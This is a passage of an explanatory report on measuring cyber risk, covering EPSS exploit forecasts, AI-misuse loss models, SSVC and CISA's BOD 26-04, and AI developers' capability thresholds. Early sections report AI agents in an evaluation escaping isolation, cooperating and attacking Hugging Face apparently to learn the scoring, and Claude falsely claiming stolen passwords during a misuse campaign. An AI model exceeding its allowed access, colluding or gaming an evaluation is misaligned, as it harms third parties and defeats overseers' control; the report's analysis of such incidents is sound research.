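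Evaluators could add defenders in stages, running the same attack on a range with no monitoring, then with ordinary commercial security software, and finally with a human team responding to alerts. A model that did almost as well in all three would be much more worrying than one that succeeded only in the first.

### What real attacks have shown so far

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack roughly 30 organizations. Claude did most of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. A few of the attacks succeeded. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

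Test results at the time gave little reason to think a model could run such a campaign alone. In AISI's results for the third quarter of 2025, the best models succeeded on only half of their attempts at apprentice tasks. But the attackers didn't need a model that could do everything, because a person could correct Claude's mistakes or move on to another target. A low score on a test without human help is therefore weak evidence that a model would be useless to a skilled group.

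The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, exposed a different gap. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the platform. METR investigated and reported in August that large numbers of supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

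This incident confirmed that AI agents can break into a real company's systems, a possibility that a capability score could have indicated beforehand. But most hacking tests give one agent a target and tell it to attack, so their scores could not have shown that the agents would choose to attack, that they could get past the restrictions meant to isolate them, or that so many would cooperate.

If AI were making attacks much more common, the change might also appear in the overall figures. Greig reports that Google's researchers counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026. That is about two-thirds more per month than in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. One likely use of AI is to compare a program before and after a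 security update, work out what the update fixed, and attack people who haven't installed it. But the Google analyst who described this said only that attackers may have found it easier than discovering new flaws.

Using VulnCheck's data, Garrity found that about 200 of the CVEs published in the first half of 2026 had evidence of exploitation within 31 days, roughly the same number as in his figures for 2024 and 2025. But the median time from publication to exploitation for all newly exploited flaws fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. Either trend could have causes other than AI, such as changes in which software criminals target. Most of that half-year also came before or soon after the large jump in test scores in April 2026, so it is too early to tell from these figures whether the jump led to more attacks.

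Garrity also examined 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for flaws in general. He concludes that the danger from AI-assisted discovery has been overhyped relative to the evidence so far. His numbers suggest that a flaw is not more attractive to criminals just because AI helped find it. But they are weaker evidence of what criminals can do with AI. The flaws were all publicly disclosed, many were found by researchers who wanted them fixed, and criminals who find a flaw with AI have no reason to report it.

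Two incidents, the Claude campaign and the Hugging Face break-in, are enough to refute the claim that AI models can hack only artificial puzzles. Investigators can also use individual cases to find abilities that the tests missed, such as cooperation between agents.

So few cases cannot show how much the risk rises with a model's score. Suppose investigators link three attacks to a high-scoring model and one to a lower-scoring model. If both models were equally likely to be involved in any attack, a split at least that uneven would still happen 62.5% of the time. The high-scoring model might also have more users, or a developer that looks harder for misuse. Attacks with open-weight models are especially easy to miss, because attackers can run the models on their own machines, where no developer can see what they do.

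A case-control study of AI's role in attacks would need records of many attacks, including failed ones and ones that didn't use AI, and the model and tools used in each. Victims often can't tell whether an attacker used a model, or which one. Developers can see some of this in their logs, so they could start by publishing, for each model, how many people use it, how many attempted attacks they detect, and how often those attempts succeed.

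## Scoring the probability of an attack

A probability is for a specific event and period, such as a 20% chance that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days. A CVSS score of 8.0 has neither, so no later event can contradict it.

A single outcome can't refute a forecast that a flaw has a 20% chance of being attacked, since the forecast allows for either result. But if a forecaster gives 1,000 flaws a 20% chance, attackers should use about 200 of them. If they use 500, the forecasts are badly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities don't match how often attacks occur. Good calibration is not enough to make forecasts useful. If attackers use 3% of all flaws each month, a forecaster who gives every flaw a 3% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose which flaws to repair.

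A team can also combine a probability with a cost. In an invented example, an online shop has a flaw that attackers have a 20% chance of using somewhere in the world in the next 30 days. The shop's team estimates that, if they do, there is a 5% chance they will break into this shop, which would cost it $300,000. The expected loss is 0.20 × 0.05 × $300,000, or $3,000. Patching tonight instead of at next month's maintenance would cost $1,000 in overtime and lost sales, so it is worth doing. If the forecast were 2%, the expected loss would be $300 and the patch could wait. The decision also depends on how well calibrated the forecast is. If flaws with a forecast of 20% are attacked only 5% of the time, the expected loss is $750, which is less than the cost of patching tonight.

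### How EPSS makes a forecast

EPSS is the best-known system of this kind. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines its score as the probability of observing any attempt to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. According to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), which describes version 3, an attempt counts even if it fails or the targeted system doesn't have the flaw. A score of 90% therefore doesn't mean a company with the flaw has a 90% chance of a break-in.

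The records of attempts come mainly from security companies and non-profits, including Fortinet, AlienVault, GreyNoise and the Shadowserver Foundation. Together they run hundreds of thousands of sensors, many of which check network traffic for signatures, the known patterns of particular attacks. Version 3 drew on 6.4 million recorded attempts.

The first version of EPSS was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. In *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) studied 25,159 vulnerabilities. Attackers had exploited 921 of them (3.7%) within a year of their publication. The researchers used logistic regression, a statistical method that assigns points to each property of a flaw and converts the total into a probability. Their worked example is BlueKeep, a flaw in Microsoft's Remote Desktop software.

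| Property of BlueKeep | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value for every flaw | −6.18 |
| Affects a Microsoft product | +2.44 |
| Attack tools include a working exploit | +2.00 |
| Exploit code is public | +1.50 |
| CVE record has ten references | +2.42 |
| Lets an attacker run code | +0.57 |
| Works remotely | +0.23 |
| Total | 2.98 |

Probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−2.98)) = 95%

Without the two items about exploit code, the total would be −0.52 and the probability 37%. The researchers calculated the points that best fitted the record of past attacks, whereas the designers of CVSS chose theirs by committee.

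Later versions are more accurate but lack this transparency. Version 3 uses 1,477 features, including the supplier, the type of weakness, the flaw's age and the availability of exploit code. Its model is a series of decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it. The most influential single feature is the number of references in the CVE record, and the most influential group of features covers published exploit code.

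A computer recalculates every score daily, because references and exploit code can appear at any time. In an earlier study cited by Hellsten and colleagues, an average of 677 vulnerabilities changed score each day, and increases were more than three times as common as decreases.

The model trains on records of recent attacks but does not use them to calculate the daily scores. FIRST gives two reasons. Scores that jumped after each attack would reveal data that the commercial partners sell. The model would also learn to give very low scores to flaws with no recorded attacks, even though the sensors may have missed attacks on them. FIRST therefore tells users to rely on direct evidence of exploitation where they have it, and to use EPSS for everything else.

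### From 12 months to 30 days

The original score covered the 12 months after a flaw's publication. Jacobs and colleagues chose that window mainly because it was the only one their data sources had in common. Since version 2, released in 2022, the score has covered the 30 days after the date of the score, so a team can get a fresh forecast for a flaw of any age. FIRST considers this the most practical window for defenders.

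The two kinds of score are not interchangeable. Hellsten and colleagues wanted annual figures for equipment on a power grid, so they assumed that each flaw's 30-day score would stay the same all year:

Probability in a year = 1 − (1 − probability in 30 days)^(365/30)

A 30-day score of 1% becomes 11.5% over a year. The researchers call the assumption naive. The formula also treats each month as independent, although attackers who use a flaw in one month are likely to use it again in the next. If attackers used the same 1% of flaws with this score every month and no others, the annual probability would still be 1%.

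### Coverage, efficiency and effort

EPSS's developers judge a repair policy by three measures. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the policy would repair. Efficiency is the share of repaired flaws that attackers exploit. Effort is the share of all flaws that the policy would repair. If a team repairs 200 flaws and attackers exploit 50 of them, efficiency is 25%. If attackers exploit 80 flaws in total, coverage is 62.5%.

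The current version of EPSS, version 5, came out in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scored 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks exploited flaws above others, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A random ranking would score about 0.025 and a perfect one would score 1. Jay Jacobs, one of the creators of EPSS, co-founded Empirical Security.

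Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* contains the latest detailed comparison of EPSS with CVSS. It compares a policy of fixing every vulnerability that scores 7.0 or higher in CVSS with an EPSS policy that has about the same coverage.

| | CVSS 7.0 or more | EPSS version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 74.6% | About the same |
| Effort | 50.7% | 6% |
| Efficiency | About 6% | 47% |

About 6 of every 100 repairs under the CVSS policy fix a vulnerability that attackers try to use in the next 30 days, compared with about 47 of every 100 under the EPSS policy. Companies repair only about 15.5% of their open vulnerabilities in a month, according to research cited in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, so they could finish the shorter EPSS list but not the CVSS list.

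EPSS users still have to choose a threshold. Tenable's *EPSS shows strong performance in predicting exploits* gives figures from a 2024 study of past scores. Repairing flaws that score 60% or more gave about 60% coverage and 80% efficiency. Lowering the threshold to 10% raised coverage to 80% but reduced efficiency to 50%.

Version 3 was also well calibrated, meaning that the rates of exploitation it predicted were close to the observed rates. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened (1 for an attack, 0 for none), was 0.0162. Any forecast that gives a rare event a low probability gets a low Brier score. Sensors recorded attacks on nearly 8,000 of about 190,000 flaws in the test month, so giving every flaw a 4.2% chance would have scored 0.040. Version 3's score was about 60% lower than that.

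These results are strong, but they come from the makers of EPSS, who tested it on the same kind of sensor data they had used to train it. EPSS has done worse in tests against CISA's KEV catalog. Koscinski and colleagues found that fewer than 20% of the Microsoft flaws in the catalog had ever scored above 50% before they were added, and concluded that EPSS rarely predicted exploitation.

That finding is a good reason not to wait for a score of 50% before patching, but it doesn't show that the probabilities are wrong. If 10,000 flaws each have a 1% chance of being exploited and 100 flaws each have a 70% chance, attackers will on average exploit about 100 from the large group and 70 from the small one. Most exploited flaws would then have low scores even though every probability was correct. To test calibration, researchers would have to include the flaws that attackers ignored. They would also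 need to know when each attack began, which KEV listing dates don't show.

### Objections and the makers' answers

CERT/CC (2022) published Jonathan Spring's critique of EPSS version 2. Spring, who belonged to the EPSS group at FIRST, called the phrase "exploited in the wild" misleading because in practice it meant an alert on a network that Fortinet or AlienVault monitored. Only about 10% of CVEs had a signature that could trigger such an alert. He guessed that the monitored networks were mostly those of medium-sized, English-speaking businesses in North America. Power stations, hospitals and factories might face different attacks.

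The makers accept much of this. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* acknowledges that the sensors are biased toward attacks over a network and poorly suited to medical devices, vehicles and industrial equipment. It argues that the data plausibly represent mass exploitation, in which criminals attack widely rather than choosing one victim. Version 4 added evidence from malware and security software on individual computers, and now draws on attacks against about 12,000 vulnerabilities a month. This probably reduces the bias, but an organization with unusual equipment should still check the scores against its own experience, as Spring recommended.

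EPSS also doesn't measure how much damage an attack would do or whether a particular network is protected. FIRST acknowledges this and describes the score as one input into a risk analysis. Jacobs and colleagues had already warned against multiplying it by a CVSS score to fill the gap. Empirical Security's *Anthropic is right about EPSS that still leaves the hard part* instead proposes training a separate model on a customer's own equipment, defenses and repair history. The company sells such models, so it has an interest in the argument, but the public score does lack this local information.

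Outsiders can't examine EPSS's data or code. FIRST says several commercial partners shared data on condition that it stay private. Spring objected that even most members of the EPSS group had no access, and that the scores could disappear if a few key people stopped donating their work. Today Empirical Security's *EPSS Models* states that the company generates the scores FIRST publishes, and the company charges for hourly updates. But secrecy is less damaging for a forecast than for a severity score, because anyone can save today's public scores and compare them next month with attacks they have recorded themselves.

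AI may cause a more serious problem by changing how attackers behave. EPSS relies on clues that build up after a flaw is published, such as references and public exploit code. An attacker who uses AI to write a private exploit within hours of publication may strike before those clues appear. According to Hellsten and colleagues, more than 22% of the exploited flaws in Koscinski and colleagues' study had no EPSS score before they were exploited. Attackers could also deliberately choose flaws with low scores, although the makers of EPSS had seen no evidence of this by 2023.

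The makers retrain the model to keep it accurate. Jacobs and colleagues expected the first version to become less accurate over time, and Empirical Security says version 3 lost only a little accuracy in two years. Empirical Security (2026) also says it trained version 5 partly "with the Mythos crisis in mind", referring to the surge of newly found flaws expected after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The slow decline between 2023 and 2025 is weak evidence of how the model would perform after a sudden change, and retraining helps only after sensors have recorded the new pattern. But users should notice if the forecasts fail, because the results come in every month.

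CSO reports that Anthropic recommends coping with the surge by patching everything in the KEV catalog first, and then every flaw above a chosen EPSS score.

### Estimating past exploitation

EPSS predicts future exploitation, but a team may also want to know whether attackers have already used a flaw. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), a NIST paper, proposes a metric that combines a flaw's past EPSS scores into a probability that attackers have ever exploited it. A flaw that scored 5% in each of twelve successive 30-day periods has a 0.95^12, or 54%, chance of never having been exploited in that time, so its probability of past exploitation is 46%.

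Adding up these probabilities for all flaws gives an estimate of how many of the flaws attackers have exploited, which analysts can compare with the length of a list such as the KEV catalog. If the estimate is far higher, the list may be missing many flaws. But the calculation assumes that each period is independent of the others, as the annual figures for the power grid do. Any errors in EPSS also carry over into the result. Mell and Spring say NIST needs industry's help to measure how well the metric performs.

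### Estimating losses from AI misuse

Some researchers now want to replace AI capability levels with estimates of harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that safety frameworks usually require safeguards when a model passes a capability test, without measuring how much risk the model adds or how much the safeguards remove. Their risk models estimate the yearly economic damage from nine kinds of attack, with and without AI.

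The nine scenarios combine types of attacker, target and method, leaving out combinations that were unrealistic, rare or unlikely to change with AI. They range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to a state spying on another government. Two pairs differ only in the size of the victim, to test whether AI helps attackers take on larger and better-defended targets.

Each model multiplies four factors:

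Yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs $200,000, so the annual loss is $20 million. If AI raised each of these four factors by only 20%, the loss would more than double, to about $41 million, because the factors are multiplied together.

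The researchers split the probability of success into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of what attackers do, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. They assume an attack fails if any necessary stage fails, so they multiply the stages' probabilities. An attacker with an 80% chance of completing each of five stages succeeds 33% of the time. Raising the chance at each stage to 90% raises the overall chance to 59%.

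The baseline describes a world in which AI gives attackers little or no help. Murray and colleagues took its figures from security companies, police, government agencies and news reports, mostly from the years before criminals widely used AI. One cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline.

To connect a model's test results to these factors, they examined more than 20 benchmarks and chose Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench is a set of 40 real flaws from programs that pay people for reporting them. The indicator for each factor is the hardest task a model can complete on one of these benchmarks. This assumes that a model able to solve a hard task can also solve the easier ones, but real models often can't. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the researchers had to infer that from hacking skill.

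The researchers asked 43 experts to estimate how each level of ability would change the factors, and nine agreed. The experts considered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For each factor and each of several benchmark tasks, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and gave a second set of estimates.

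This took too long to repeat for all nine scenarios. For the others, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

Finally, a computer simulation combined the estimates. It picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and calculated the loss. Repeating this many times produced a range of possible losses.

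### What the simulations found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of October 2025 raised the estimated loss above the baseline. A hypothetical model that could solve all the benchmark tasks raised it significantly further. Neither novices nor experts consistently benefited more from AI, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. AI helped most with the stages of getting into a network, running malicious code and causing the final damage.

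The estimates are very uncertain. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and that disagreement grew as the tasks got harder. One expert, apparently overlooking the baseline figure, estimated that AI would cut a factor to a third of its baseline. In the ransomware scenario, the average loss was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results because a minority of extremely costly outcomes raised it.

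Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The calculated increase in total loss was sometimes more than ten times as large with the human estimates as with Claude's. Claude's five invented experts also agreed with each other more closely than the real experts did, but this is not good evidence of accuracy because all five came from the same model.

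Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The October 2025 figures are also out of date because they predate the large improvement in models' hacking results in 2026.

### The Bayesian network proposal

Murray and colleagues organize their estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box represents an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows one quantity affecting another. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to decide when an AI model's cyber risk becomes unacceptable. It reports that developers' existing thresholds often rely on capability alone and have little connection to evidence about attacks. Several use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying an amount.

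Jackson and colleagues illustrate their approach with phishing, in which an attacker tricks people into revealing passwords or opening malicious files. AI can make phishing messages more convincing, tailor them to each victim and send more of them, but it can also help companies block them. A network can include all of these effects, and analysts can update one part of it when new evidence arrives.

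In a simplified, invented network, 40% of fraudulent emails get past a company's filter, 10% of the people who receive them click, and half of those who click reveal a usable password. Each email has a 2% chance of success. If a trial shows that messages written by AI double the share of people who click, the chance rises to 4%. If the company's own AI then halves the share of emails that pass the filter, the chance falls back to 2%. A test of the model's writing ability would detect only the first change.

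Analysts can also use the network to reason backwards from outcomes to assumptions. If companies report many more stolen passwords than it predicts, analysts can work out which assumption most likely needs to change. Jackson and colleagues offer this as a method for setting thresholds and don't propose a single definitive one.

### Learning from outcomes or from experts

EPSS is trained on records of real attacks, and its forecasts are checked each month against the attacks that occurred. The probabilities in the AI risk models come mostly from people's judgement, or from an AI system imitating it, and there are no comparable regular results to correct them against.

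Even perfect records of cybercrime wouldn't be enough to measure uplift, which is the difference between the losses that occur and those that would have occurred without AI. Nobody can observe the second figure. A forecast of total losses also takes at least a year to check, and developers release new models in that time.

Researchers could test some of the parts sooner. They could have people attempt one stage of an attack with and without a model, and compare the difference in results with the experts' estimates. They could also ask the experts to forecast numbers that others already track, such as how many ransomware attacks will be reported next quarter. Experts who forecast badly would deserve less weight on questions that nobody can check.

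### Explicit estimates and false precision

Murray and colleagues argue that publishing specific numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree, much as a CVSS vector string does. If one analyst rates a model's cyber risk "High" and another rates it "Medium", they may find that they disagree only about the number of attackers, and can then look for evidence on that. A capability level used to justify safeguards also depends on assumptions about attackers and losses, even if nobody has written them down. Murray and colleagues add that nuclear power and other high-risk industries moved from qualitative to quantitative assessment for similar reasons.

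The opposite danger is that people will trust the numbers too much. Readers of CVSS ignored repeated warnings that the score didn't measure risk, and a loss in dollars looks even more authoritative. Multiplying uncertain factors also magnifies their errors. If each of the four factors could be twice or half its estimated value, the estimated loss could be 16 times too high or too low. A developer that wanted to release a model could understate the loss by choosing an optimistic but plausible-looking value for each factor.

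On balance, the explicit estimates are more useful, provided analysts always publish the ranges with the results. Even a very wide range can be enough to make a decision. Suppose a model's misuse would cause between $10 million and $160 million in losses, and a safeguard would prevent 30% of them, saving between $3 million and $48 million. The safeguard is worthwhile anywhere in that range if it costs $1 million. If it costs $10 million, whether it is worthwhile depends on the true figure, and the developer needs better evidence before relying on the estimate.

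## Turning assessments into decisions

Someone who has a severity score, a capability level or a loss estimate still has to decide what to do. A hospital must choose between patching a server tonight and waiting for the next maintenance window. An AI developer must decide whether to release a model, and to whom. Either can decide case by case or write down in advance which findings lead to which action.

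### An action instead of a score

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), the word-based alternative to CVSS from Spring and colleagues, is a written rule of this sort for software flaws. An analyst answers a few multiple-choice questions and looks up the action for that combination of answers in a table, without doing any arithmetic.

The method assumes that people need a decision about a flaw more than they need to know its severity. CERT/CC therefore wants its users to be clear about who is deciding. A software company decides whether to write a patch, while its customers decide when to install it, so the two need different tables. Priorities also differ between industries, such as aviation and word processing. But CERT/CC wants to keep the number of groups small, because the people who issue and use the recommendations have to manage them all.

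Both the answers and the results are in words, although CERT/CC accepts that a number is sometimes enough to make a decision. Its example is a parent who takes a child with a temperature of 40.5°C straight to the hospital.

CERT/CC also wants the method to rely on evidence that people can get. Current attacks and local conditions are main questions in SSVC, whereas CVSS makes them optional. The reasoning should be open, and an interested, competent non-expert should be able to follow an explanation of the result. CERT/CC claims only to be looking for a method that meets all these goals, not to have found the best possible one.

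The SSVC table for organizations that install patches has four questions.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Exploitation: are attackers using the flaw? | No evidence; public proof of concept; active attacks |
| Exposure: how easily can attackers reach the system? | Small; controlled; open |
| Automatable: can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to exploiting them? | No; yes |
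| Human impact: what would an attack do to people's safety and the organization's work? | Low; medium; high; very high |

These answers make 72 combinations (3 × 3 × 2 × 4), and each leads to one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | What the organization does |
|---|---|
| Defer | Nothing for now |
| Scheduled | Fixes the flaw during regular maintenance |
| Out-of-cycle | Fixes it sooner, at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary |
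| Immediate | Puts all its resources into the fix, and stops normal operations if necessary |

Suppose a hospital and a bakery run the same program, and attackers are exploiting a flaw in it with automated tools. The hospital's copy can be reached from the internet, and an intruder could stop the hospital from treating patients. Its exposure is open and its human impact very high, so the outcome is Immediate. The bakery runs the program on one well-protected computer it could easily do without. Its exposure is small and its human impact low, so it can fix the flaw during scheduled maintenance.

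The CVSS base score would be the same for both. An outside organization could answer the questions about exploitation and automation for everyone, but only the hospital and the bakery can answer the other two.

### What a decision table hides

The categories are coarse. A rough demonstration of an attack and a polished tool that works every time can both count as a public proof of concept. Two organizations that differ only slightly may get different outcomes because one is rated medium impact and the other high. CERT/CC wanted clear decisions without the overlap it saw in a CVSS score of 8.9, but those decisions can still depend on doubtful answers.

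The table also contains value judgements, such as how much extra exposure makes up for the absence of known attacks. Spring and his colleagues criticized the CVSS formula for weighing things that have no common unit against each other, and the table does this too. But a reader can find the relevant row in the table and argue about it. A hospital that thinks one outcome is too slow can change that row without affecting the others, whereas the designers of CVSS found that correcting one vector's score shifted others.

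Sorting flaws into only four outcomes produces ties. If a company has 10,000 unpatched flaws and 5% of them are rated Immediate, it has 500 flaws to fix at once and no guidance about the order. Its team could sort those 500 by their EPSS probability of exploitation. This uses the forecast only to break ties, so the team never has to multiply a probability by an ordinal score.

### Four questions for federal agencies

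On June 10, 2026, CISA adapted SSVC into a binding rule for civilian federal agencies, *BOD 26-04* (2026). It replaced the severity-based deadlines of 2019 and a 2021 directive on flaws in the KEV catalog. According to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), the 2021 directive gave agencies 14 days to fix recent flaws and six months to fix older ones.

The deadline now depends on four yes-or-no questions:

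- Can untrusted people reach the system over a public network?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the result for all 16 combinations. The table below arranges them in a grid.

| | Automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Not automatable, partial control |
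|---|---|---|---|---|
| In KEV, exposed | 3 days + forensic check | 3 days | 3 days + forensic check | 14 days |
| In KEV, not exposed | 3 days + forensic check | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, not exposed | 60 days | 60 days | Next upgrade | Next upgrade |

"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the system. In a forensic check, the agency looks for signs that an attacker has already broken in, since a patch doesn't remove an intruder. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes the recommended schedule. Staff should decide within two hours of a KEV listing whether they need a check. Before patching, they should save the contents of the computer's memory, which would be lost if the machine were switched off. They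 should finish a report within 72 hours.

The new rule treats the two 9.8 flaws from the earlier example differently. If attackers can automate both attacks, an agency has three days to fix the gateway and must check it forensically, but has 60 days to fix the laboratory computer. The rule can also make a flaw with a modest score urgent. The 2019 directive set no deadline for Medium flaws, but an agency now has three days to fix any listed flaw on an exposed system if attackers can automate the attack.

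Agencies can extend a patching deadline by reducing a system's exposure. If an unlisted flaw gives attackers total control and they can automate its use, an agency has three days to patch a system exposed to the internet. Taking the system off the internet extends the deadline to 60 days. This rewards agencies for a measure that also protects them against undiscovered flaws.

CISA made the change partly because of AI. It warns that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on unpatched systems. Defenders were already slow to patch. Tenable, citing Verizon's figures for 2025, reports that organizations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a full fix was 43 days.

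Faster deadlines for some flaws are realistic only if others can wait. In a trial at one large agency, CISA found that 1% of vulnerability instances needed action within three days and that more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. An agency with more internet-facing systems would have more urgent work.

### What the directive leaves out

CISA doesn't ask what an agency would lose in an attack. A website that lists cafeteria menus and a system that pays benefits get the same deadline if they match on the questions CISA does ask. Verma and Hindman (2026), in *SSVC just got teeth. Half the decision was never in the CVE*, point out that CISA dropped SSVC's questions about the organization's mission and public well-being, and added one about exposure, which is easier to measure. The change makes agencies easier to audit but removes much of what made SSVC specific to each stakeholder.

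The exposure question is coarse, because "not exposed" covers both an office computer one step away from a public web server and the laboratory computer with no network connection. If CISA added the laboratory computer's flaw to the KEV catalog, its agency would have three days to patch the computer and check it for signs of intrusion, even though it sits in a locked room.

CISA states that it publishes the answers to the other three questions for every CVE, but Verma and Hindman write that its main program for doing so covered fewer than half of CVEs in June. In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein warns that the information about automation and control may be incomplete or hard to verify. It also objects that the guidance doesn't address flaws without a patch or flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them.

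Late listing is a weakness, since the catalog lacked most of the newly exploited flaws that attackers used against VulnCheck's decoys. But it matters least for the most dangerous flaws. If a flaw is exposed, automatable and gives total control, the deadline is three days with or without a listing, so a late listing means the agency misses only the forensic check. Late listing matters most for internal systems, where a listing can change the deadline from the next upgrade to 14 days.

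Attackers also combine flaws, but agencies look up each one separately. Verma and Hindman give the example of a flaw in an internet-facing IBM server, which lets an attacker in, and a Windows flaw that lets the attacker spread through the internal network. Neither was in the KEV catalog, and they argue that the directive lets agencies defer both. This overstates the case, because the directive doesn't let agencies leave an exposed flaw until the next upgrade. They would have at most 60 days to fix the server flaw, or three days if it were automatable and gave total control. The internal flaw could well be deferred, though, even on a network where attackers could reach it through the server.

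Wiley Rein calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". In an early case, a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, an internet-facing gateway, became public on June 9. CISA added it to the catalog on June 11 and set a deadline of June 14, a Sunday. Agencies have until December 7 to meet the new timelines in general, so it is not yet known how many can.

Verma and Hindman also note that a team with 40 flaws in the three-day group still has to choose which to fix first. They work for Securin, which sells a score for making that choice, but the objection is fair. DePinto and Wang, in *How CISA's BOD 26-04 changes vulnerability prioritization*, add that the organization has to know who is responsible for each repair.

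### Capability thresholds

AI developers' safety frameworks also connect assessments to actions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that developers specify in advance which capabilities would worry them, when they will test for them, and how the results will affect development or release. METR reviewed published frameworks in December 2025 and found they commonly cover cyberattacks and combine capability thresholds with security measures and limits on release.

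The next table compares the threshold designs in three frameworks from 2025: version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Developers revise these documents often, so their current rules may differ.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
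|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber level | High: the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | No formal threshold; cyber operations are a capability to investigate | Uplift level 1: the model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Evidence | Automated tests, and closer assessment by experts | Specialized tests and advice from cyber experts | Early-warning tests, then a fuller assessment |
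| What follows | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release | Possibly tiered access or a gradual release | Tighter security for the model, and a reviewed argument that release is safe |
| Who decides | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies |

OpenAI also defined a Critical level, for models that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A model that reached this level would require safeguards during development as well as before release.

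Suppose a model completes AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could agree on that result and still disagree about how to respond. OpenAI would have to decide whether a network with no active defenders is "reasonably hardened" under its definition. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much harm the model would add, which also depends on who could use it and what they could do without it. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the result would prompt further investigation but no set response.

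SSVC's goals help identify these frameworks' strengths. All three clearly state that the developer decides, and they describe the capability in words instead of relying on an ordinal score. Google DeepMind's threshold comes closest to describing risk because it refers to added harm. OpenAI's is easier to test because evaluators can watch a model attempt a whole operation.

They are weaker on evidence and transparency. A test result doesn't directly show added harm on a severe scale, and none of the frameworks has a table that maps particular results to a level. The required action is also less definite than in CISA's directive. An agency can check whether it installed a patch within 14 days, but deciding whether a risk has been "sufficiently" reduced takes a second judgement, after the one about the level. Under each framework, the company that makes both judgements would also bear the cost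 of delaying a release. The frameworks have no comparable rules for other affected parties, such as a hospital that needs to know how to respond when a more capable model comes out.

Showing that a model is below a threshold is harder than showing that it has reached one. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that companies justify releases partly by citing upper limits on a model's risk, and that tests that can establish those limits are running out. A model that fails a hard test under generous conditions may well be below the threshold, but once a model passes every test, the results no longer provide that reassurance. The essay suggests testing models on unsolved problems. This would add some harder tests, but failing to solve a famous open problem wouldn't show that a model can't break into an ordinary company.

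### Using a benchmark score as the trigger

A developer could avoid these judgements by tying safeguards directly to a test score. One proposal from July 2025 set the threshold at 0.6 on Cybench, or 24 of its 40 challenges. This resembles the payment-card rule that fails a scan if it finds any flaw scoring 4.0 or higher, and it would be just as easy to audit.

Even so, the number alone doesn't define the rule. Suppose a model solves an average of 21 challenges per attempt and solves 27 at least once in ten attempts. It is below the line on pass@1 (0.53) but above it on pass@10 (0.68). A better scaffold or a larger token budget could also move it above the line. The rule would have to fix the number of attempts, the scaffold and the token budget, and the developer would have to put as much effort into the test as a determined attacker would.

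A public benchmark also becomes a poor test once safeguards depend on it. A developer could keep a model below 0.6 by leaving out training data that helps with capture-the-flag puzzles, without making the model much less useful to criminals. A model that had seen the solutions during training could pass 0.6 without having the skill. Once the leading models have all passed 0.6, the threshold no longer distinguishes among them.

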